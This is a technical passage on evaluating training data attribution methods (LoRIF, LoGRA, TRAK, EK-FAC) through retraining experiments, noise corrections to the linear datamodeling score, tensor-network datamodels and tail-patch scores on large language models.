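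Using so little data kept the total compute manageable. Each run took 384 steps, while a run on the full corpus of 232,585 sequences takes about 87,000 with the same batch size and number of epochs. All 2,550 runs together therefore took about as many steps as 11 runs on the full corpus.

The researchers measured how each removal changed the loss on 487 held-out passages, or queries, and averaged the changes over the 50 seeds. They also averaged each method's estimates over the 50 models trained on all the data. For each query, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between estimates and measured effects across the 50 removed sequences. The table gives the averages over queries:

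| Method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |

Both correlations are clearly above zero, but neither is high. If the estimates and effects are roughly Gaussian, a Spearman correlation of 0.397 means that LoRIF orders about 64% of pairs of sequences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may come from noise that remains in the measured effects after averaging over 50 seeds.

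The intervals are too narrow for comparing methods in general. The researchers computed them by resampling the queries, but every query used the same 50 removals and the same training runs. Removing a different 50 sequences could give noticeably different correlations. However, LoRIF also beat LoGRA in the LDS test on the full corpus.

The researchers chose the sequences at random before computing any estimates, so the results apply to typical training examples. This makes the test harder than those of Koh and Liang or Basu and colleagues, who mainly removed examples with large estimates.

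They also removed groups of sequences from the full corpus, chosen separately for each of ten queries, and retrained with three seeds. They then measured the query's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Removing the 128 sequences with the highest LoRIF scores, about 0.06% of the corpus, raised perplexity by 0.87 on average, while removing the 128 with the lowest scores reduced it by 0.07. The scores predicted the direction of both changes, but the difference between LoRIF and LoGRA was too small to measure reliably for groups of this size.

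### Why the researchers paired the seeds

The output of a model trained without example $i$ under seed $s$ has three parts:

$$f_{i,s}=\mu_i+a_s+b_{i,s}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average output over seeds, which the researchers wanted to know. The term $a_s$ is a shift that seed $s$ causes in every run, whichever example is removed, and $b_{i,s}$ is the variation specific to seed $s$ and the removal of example $i$.

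For each seed, all 51 runs started from the same weights and used the same batches, apart from the removed sequence. The researchers also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and made the software deterministic. The shift $a_s$ was therefore the same for all 50 removals and could not affect their ranking. If every run had used a new seed, the shift would have differed between removals and added to the noise.

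Pairing does not remove $b_{i,s}$. A missing sequence may raise the loss on a query under one seed and lower it under another. Only averaging over seeds reduces this term.

### Good estimates with correlations near zero

A perfect estimate of the average effects can still have almost no correlation with the results of single retrainings. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true average effects across examples, and suppose that each retraining adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging over $R$ seeds leaves noise of $\sigma^2/R$, so the correlation for a perfect estimate is

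$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/R}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(R\,\tau^2)}}.$$

If the noise in one run is 20 times as large as a typical difference between effects, the correlation is 0.05 with one seed, 0.33 with 50 and 0.71 with 400. Reaching 0.90 takes about 1,700 seeds.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed this pattern in a small network trained on UCI Concrete, a dataset on the strength of concrete. They removed single training examples, retrained the network, and compared its outputs on one query with estimates from unrolling, which follows an example's effect through every later training step. The correlation was close to zero across individual runs, but it rose when they averaged both the outputs and the estimates over seeds, approaching 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. They chose the seeds for the original and retrained models independently, so averaging over enough seeds can work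 without pairing them.

They concluded that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." Their evidence shows that a correlation near zero in a single set of retrainings is weak evidence against a method that estimates average effects. However, it comes from one query and a small network, so it does not show that estimates for large networks would be equally good after averaging.

If the effect of one example shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the dataset size, and the noise stays the same, the number of independent seeds needed for a given correlation grows as $n^2$. Going from 1,024 sequences to all 232,585 would take about 52,000 times as many seeds. Pairing may slow this growth, because under smooth training the remaining noise $b_{i,s}$ should shrink along with the effect.

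### Changes beyond the average

Removing a training example can change more than the average output over seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the term "distributional training data attribution" for predicting the whole distribution of retrained outputs. They estimate this distribution by training on the full dataset with several seeds, then adding to each model's output the change they estimate that removing the example would cause in that model. These estimated changes can differ between seeds, so they can alter the spread of the outputs as well as the mean.

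The ranking of the training data depends heavily on which change we measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used retraining to rank random subsets of the data by their effect on the mean output and on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets on Concrete and 11% on MNIST. Ranking by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another, agreed more closely with ranking by the mean, with overlaps of 47% and 54%. All the methods they tested except unrolling predicted changes in variance poorly.

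They also give a mathematical reason why influence functions can be useful in networks whose loss isn't convex. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate, training converges to local minima, and the shape of the loss meets some further assumptions, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function at the minimum, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. On Concrete, the correlation between predictions from unrolling and from influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the outputs.

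This result concerns agreement between two linear approximations. It does not bound the error that either one makes when an example disappears completely.

### Correcting the LDS for noise

The LDS also compares estimates with noisy retraining results, usually averaged over about five seeds per subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much the remaining noise lowers the score and shows how to correct for it.

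Let $F(S)$ be the output after training on subset $S$, averaged over all possible seeds, and let $G(S)$ be the prediction from summed influence estimates. Averaging over $R$ actual seeds gives $\bar f_R(S)$, which equals $F(S)$ plus noise. The noise has a mean of zero and is independent of $G$, so it doesn't change the covariance with the predictions. It does increase the variance of the outputs:

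$$\mathrm{Cov}(G,\bar f_R)=\mathrm{Cov}(G,F),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar f_R)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

Here $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F$ across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance of one run. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(G,\bar f_R)=\frac{\mathrm{Corr}(G,F)}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}},\qquad \nu=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

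The noise ratio $\nu$ is the variation between seeds divided by the variation between subsets. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, its median over test images is 3.43. With five seeds, noise divides the true correlation by $\sqrt{1+3.43/5}\approx1.30$, so a true correlation of 0.50 appears as about 0.385. This divisor doesn't depend on the number of subsets, so testing more of them doesn't help.

To correct the score, Vary and colleagues train $R \geq 2$ models on each subset. The variance between models trained on the same subset estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and subtracting $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the variance of the averaged outputs gives an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$. For example, suppose the averaged outputs of two models have a variance of 2.7 across subsets, and the outputs of models trained on the same subset have a variance of 3.4. The variance without noise is then $2.7-3.4/2=1.0$,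 and the measured correlation should be multiplied by $\sqrt{2.7/1.0}\approx1.64$.

Correcting the score takes fewer training runs than averaging the noise away. With a fixed number of runs $N$, using more seeds per subset means testing fewer subsets. Even with the best balance, the guaranteed error of simple averaging shrinks only as $N^{-1/3}$, while the corrected score's error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it. Vary and colleagues could also reproduce a conventional five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer runs.

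The derivation uses Pearson correlation, but the LDS uses Spearman. If predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian, the two are related by

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac6\pi\arcsin\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}.$$

Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and numbers of seeds and models, the average discrepancy from the Gaussian prediction stayed below 0.006, so the conversion works well here, although the outputs on QNLI and WikiText-2 are not exactly Gaussian.

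### What the correction does to published scores

Vary and colleagues tested TRAK and EK-FAC on all three of their main tasks, SOURCE on CIFAR-10, and TracIn on QNLI and WikiText-2 (a smaller set of Wikipedia text). They plot the corrected scores without tabulating them, but they report an uncorrected LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on WikiText-2, with estimates averaged over ten models.

We can apply the formula to this score and to two of Park and colleagues' scores for TRAK, all from tests with five seeds per subset. The corrected values are approximate, because they use a median noise ratio instead of a separate one for each query:

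| Task | Noise ratio | LDS of a perfect estimate | Method and measured LDS | LDS without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.75 | TRAK, 0.271 | 0.35 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.98 | TRAK, 0.416 | 0.42 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.96 | EK-FAC, 0.464 | 0.48 |

Noise explains about half of the difference between TRAK's scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI. But it explains only a small part of why all these scores fall below 1, so most of the error comes from the estimates themselves or from the assumption that they can be summed.

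The correction also doesn't change how methods rank on any one query, because it divides all their Pearson correlations by the same number. It matters most when comparing scores from different datasets or from tests with different numbers of seeds.

The estimates also contain noise because they depend on which trained model they come from. This noise divides the correlation by about $\sqrt{1+c}$ for a single model and $\sqrt{1+c/E}$ for an average over $E$ models, where $c$ is the ratio of the noise to the variance of the average prediction. Vary and colleagues use this to predict the score of a large group of models from that of a small group. With estimates from two models, or five for the noisier single-network version of TRAK on CIFAR-10, their predictions were within 0.008 of the measured scores.

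The same formula fits Park and colleagues' results on the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. TRAK's LDS was 0.096 with one network and 0.516 with 100, which implies that $c$ is about 38. With that value, the formula predicts 0.205 for five networks, and the measured score was 0.203. It also predicts that the score would level off at about 0.61 as TRAK averaged more networks.

A smaller error arises because a Spearman correlation calculated from $M$ subsets is usually too close to zero. Its expected value is

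$$\frac{(M-2)\,\rho+3\,\tau_K}{M+1},$$

where $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau_K$ is Kendall's $\tau$, which is usually smaller. For Gaussian data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the expected Spearman correlation is too low by 0.041 with 10 subsets and by only 0.004 with 100. Correcting this bias let Vary and colleagues match the accuracy of 96 subsets with 32 when scoring TRAK on CIFAR-10.

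### From random halves to single examples

The noise ratios above come from training on random halves of the data. Removing a single example produces a much weaker signal. If the effects of examples are additive, the variance between random halves is $n/4$ times the variance between the effects of single examples. The noise ratio for single removals is therefore about $\nu n/4$.

On CIFAR-10, this is $3.43\times12{,}500$, or about 43,000. A perfect estimate would have a correlation of 0.005 with the results of retraining once per image. For each image removed, reaching 0.9 would take about 180,000 independent seeds, or more than a month of computation at 17 seconds per run. These figures are optimistic because they use the effects of images in half-size training sets, and effects are usually smaller in the full set.

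The same reasoning gives a very rough estimate of the noise in *LoRIF*'s test, which used the same model, batch size, learning rate and number of epochs as the WikiText-2 experiment by Vary and colleagues. The WikiText-2 training set has 4,656 sequences, so the ratio for single removals is about $0.39\times1{,}164=454$ in training sets of half that size. Effects should be about 2.3 times larger in a set of 1,024, which lowers the ratio to about 88. With 50 seeds, a perfect estimate would then have a correlation of about 0.6. The actual limit was probably higher, because the runs were shorter and had no dropout. Noise could still explain a sizeable part of the gap between LoRIF's 0.397 and 1.

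Using random subsets avoids much of the noise, but a high LDS doesn't guarantee good estimates for most examples. Suppose 100 training examples have effects of about 10, some positive and some negative, and another 9,900 have effects of about 0.1. A method that estimates the 100 large effects correctly and gives zero for all the others would have a Pearson correlation of 0.995 with the summed effects of random subsets, even though it would be useless for ranking 99% of the training set.

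### Effects that don't add up

The LDS also scores only sums of separate estimates. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe cases in which no such sum can predict the results of retraining. In one example, a model needs two facts to answer a question. Training groups 1 and 2 both contain the first fact, and groups 3 and 4 both contain the second. If $z_j$ is 1 when group $j$ is in the training set and 0 otherwise, the outcome is

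$$v=(z_1+z_2-z_1z_2)\,(z_3+z_4-z_3z_4).$$

This is 1 if the model can answer the question and 0 if it can't. With all four groups present, removing any single group changes nothing, so all four leave-one-out effects are zero. Removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model lose the first fact, so it can no longer answer, but adding up their leave-one-out effects predicts no change.

A linear datamodel, with one fixed weight per group, does no better in this respect. The least-squares fit to all 16 possible training sets gives every group a weight of 0.375:

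| Groups in the training set | Outcome | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| None | 0 | −0.19 |

Across the 16 sets, the linear predictions have a correlation of 0.76 with the outcomes, which would be a good score in most attribution tests. But the fit predicts that removing group 1 from the full set lowers the outcome by 0.375, when the true effect is zero. It also predicts the same outcome for every pair of groups, whether the pair is useful or not. An LDS test that kept exactly two of the four groups would reveal this failure.

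Heidari and colleagues replace the sum with a tensor network, a compact formula that allows many groups to interact. One version adds up $R$ products, each with one factor per group:

$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^R\prod_{j=1}^d(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j).$$

Multiplying the factors produces interactions among any number of groups, but the formula has only $2dR$ adjustable numbers. With 24 groups and $R=4$, that is 192, compared with almost 17 million entries in a complete table of outcomes. Another version links the groups in a chain and can represent the four-group example compactly if interchangeable groups are adjacent.

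They tested both versions on an arithmetic task in which a transformer had to combine three steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Some of the 24 training groups taught the same step and others taught different ones. Each observation came from a transformer trained from scratch on a different selection of groups. With 1,024 observations, the linear datamodel's mean squared error was 67% of the variance in outcomes, and the chain version's was 7%. Doubling the number of observations from 512 barely improved the linear model, which suggests that its main problem was the missing interactions.

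The tensor network's advantage over the linear datamodel was smaller on tasks that Heidari and colleagues had not designed. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on facts about sports and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes and a single tensor network explained 67%. These results show that strong interactions are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary training data. The method still needs many retrained models, and the tests involve small numbers of groups instead of thousands of separate examples.

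### Models too large to retrain

*LoRIF* uses the tail-patch score, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, on Apertus-70B and OLMo-3-7B, where an LDS test is impractical. The score is the rise in the probability of a query's text after one more training step, here on the $k$ examples that a method ranks highest.

A first-order approximation shows what the score rewards. If $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the query and $g_i$ is the gradient on training example $i$, one ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of the query by about

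$$\frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k g_q^\top g_i.$$

This is the inner product of gradients that TracIn uses, taken at the end of training, and it contains no inverse Hessian. For a small enough step, the best examples to choose would therefore be those with the largest inner products, even though the inverse Hessian can matter a great deal for predicting the effect of removing examples.

In practice, methods that included curvature did better:

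| Model | Method | Stored data | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Similarity of hidden states | 17 GiB | 0.14% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Inner product of gradients | 1,639 GiB | 0.41% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, smaller projection | 81 GiB | 0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger projection | 647 GiB | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, smaller projection | 334 GiB | 0.26% |
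| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger projection | 1,335 GiB | 0.39% |

Errors from random projection may explain the result for the inner product, or the step may have been too large for the first-order approximation. The scores are comparable between methods on one model, but not between models. The researchers used 8 examples and a learning rate of 0.00001 for OLMo, and 48 examples and a learning rate of 0.000003 for Apertus. They tuned these settings by hand so that the step would have a noticeable effect without damaging the model.

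The tail-patch score can also miss the examples that matter most. In the two-point example from the section on kernel ridge regression, with $\lambda=0.01$, removing example 1 lowers the prediction by 0.66. The model already fits that example almost perfectly, so one more gradient step on it with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the prediction by only about 0.001. A method that ignores such memorised examples would score almost as well on this test, even though removing them could have a large effect.

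The main evidence for the tail-patch score is still its relationship with the LDS on GPT-2 small. Hidden-state similarity, a method that doesn't use gradients, fit that relationship worst. Nobody has checked whether the relationship holds for Apertus-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, because checking would require the retraining that the score is meant to avoid.

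They also asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each method's top-ranked training example was to the query. For Apertus-70B, LoRIF averaged 2.91 and LoGRA 2.24. Relevant examples are easier for a person to interpret, but Park and colleagues' experiment with mT5 showed that relevance is not the same as influence.
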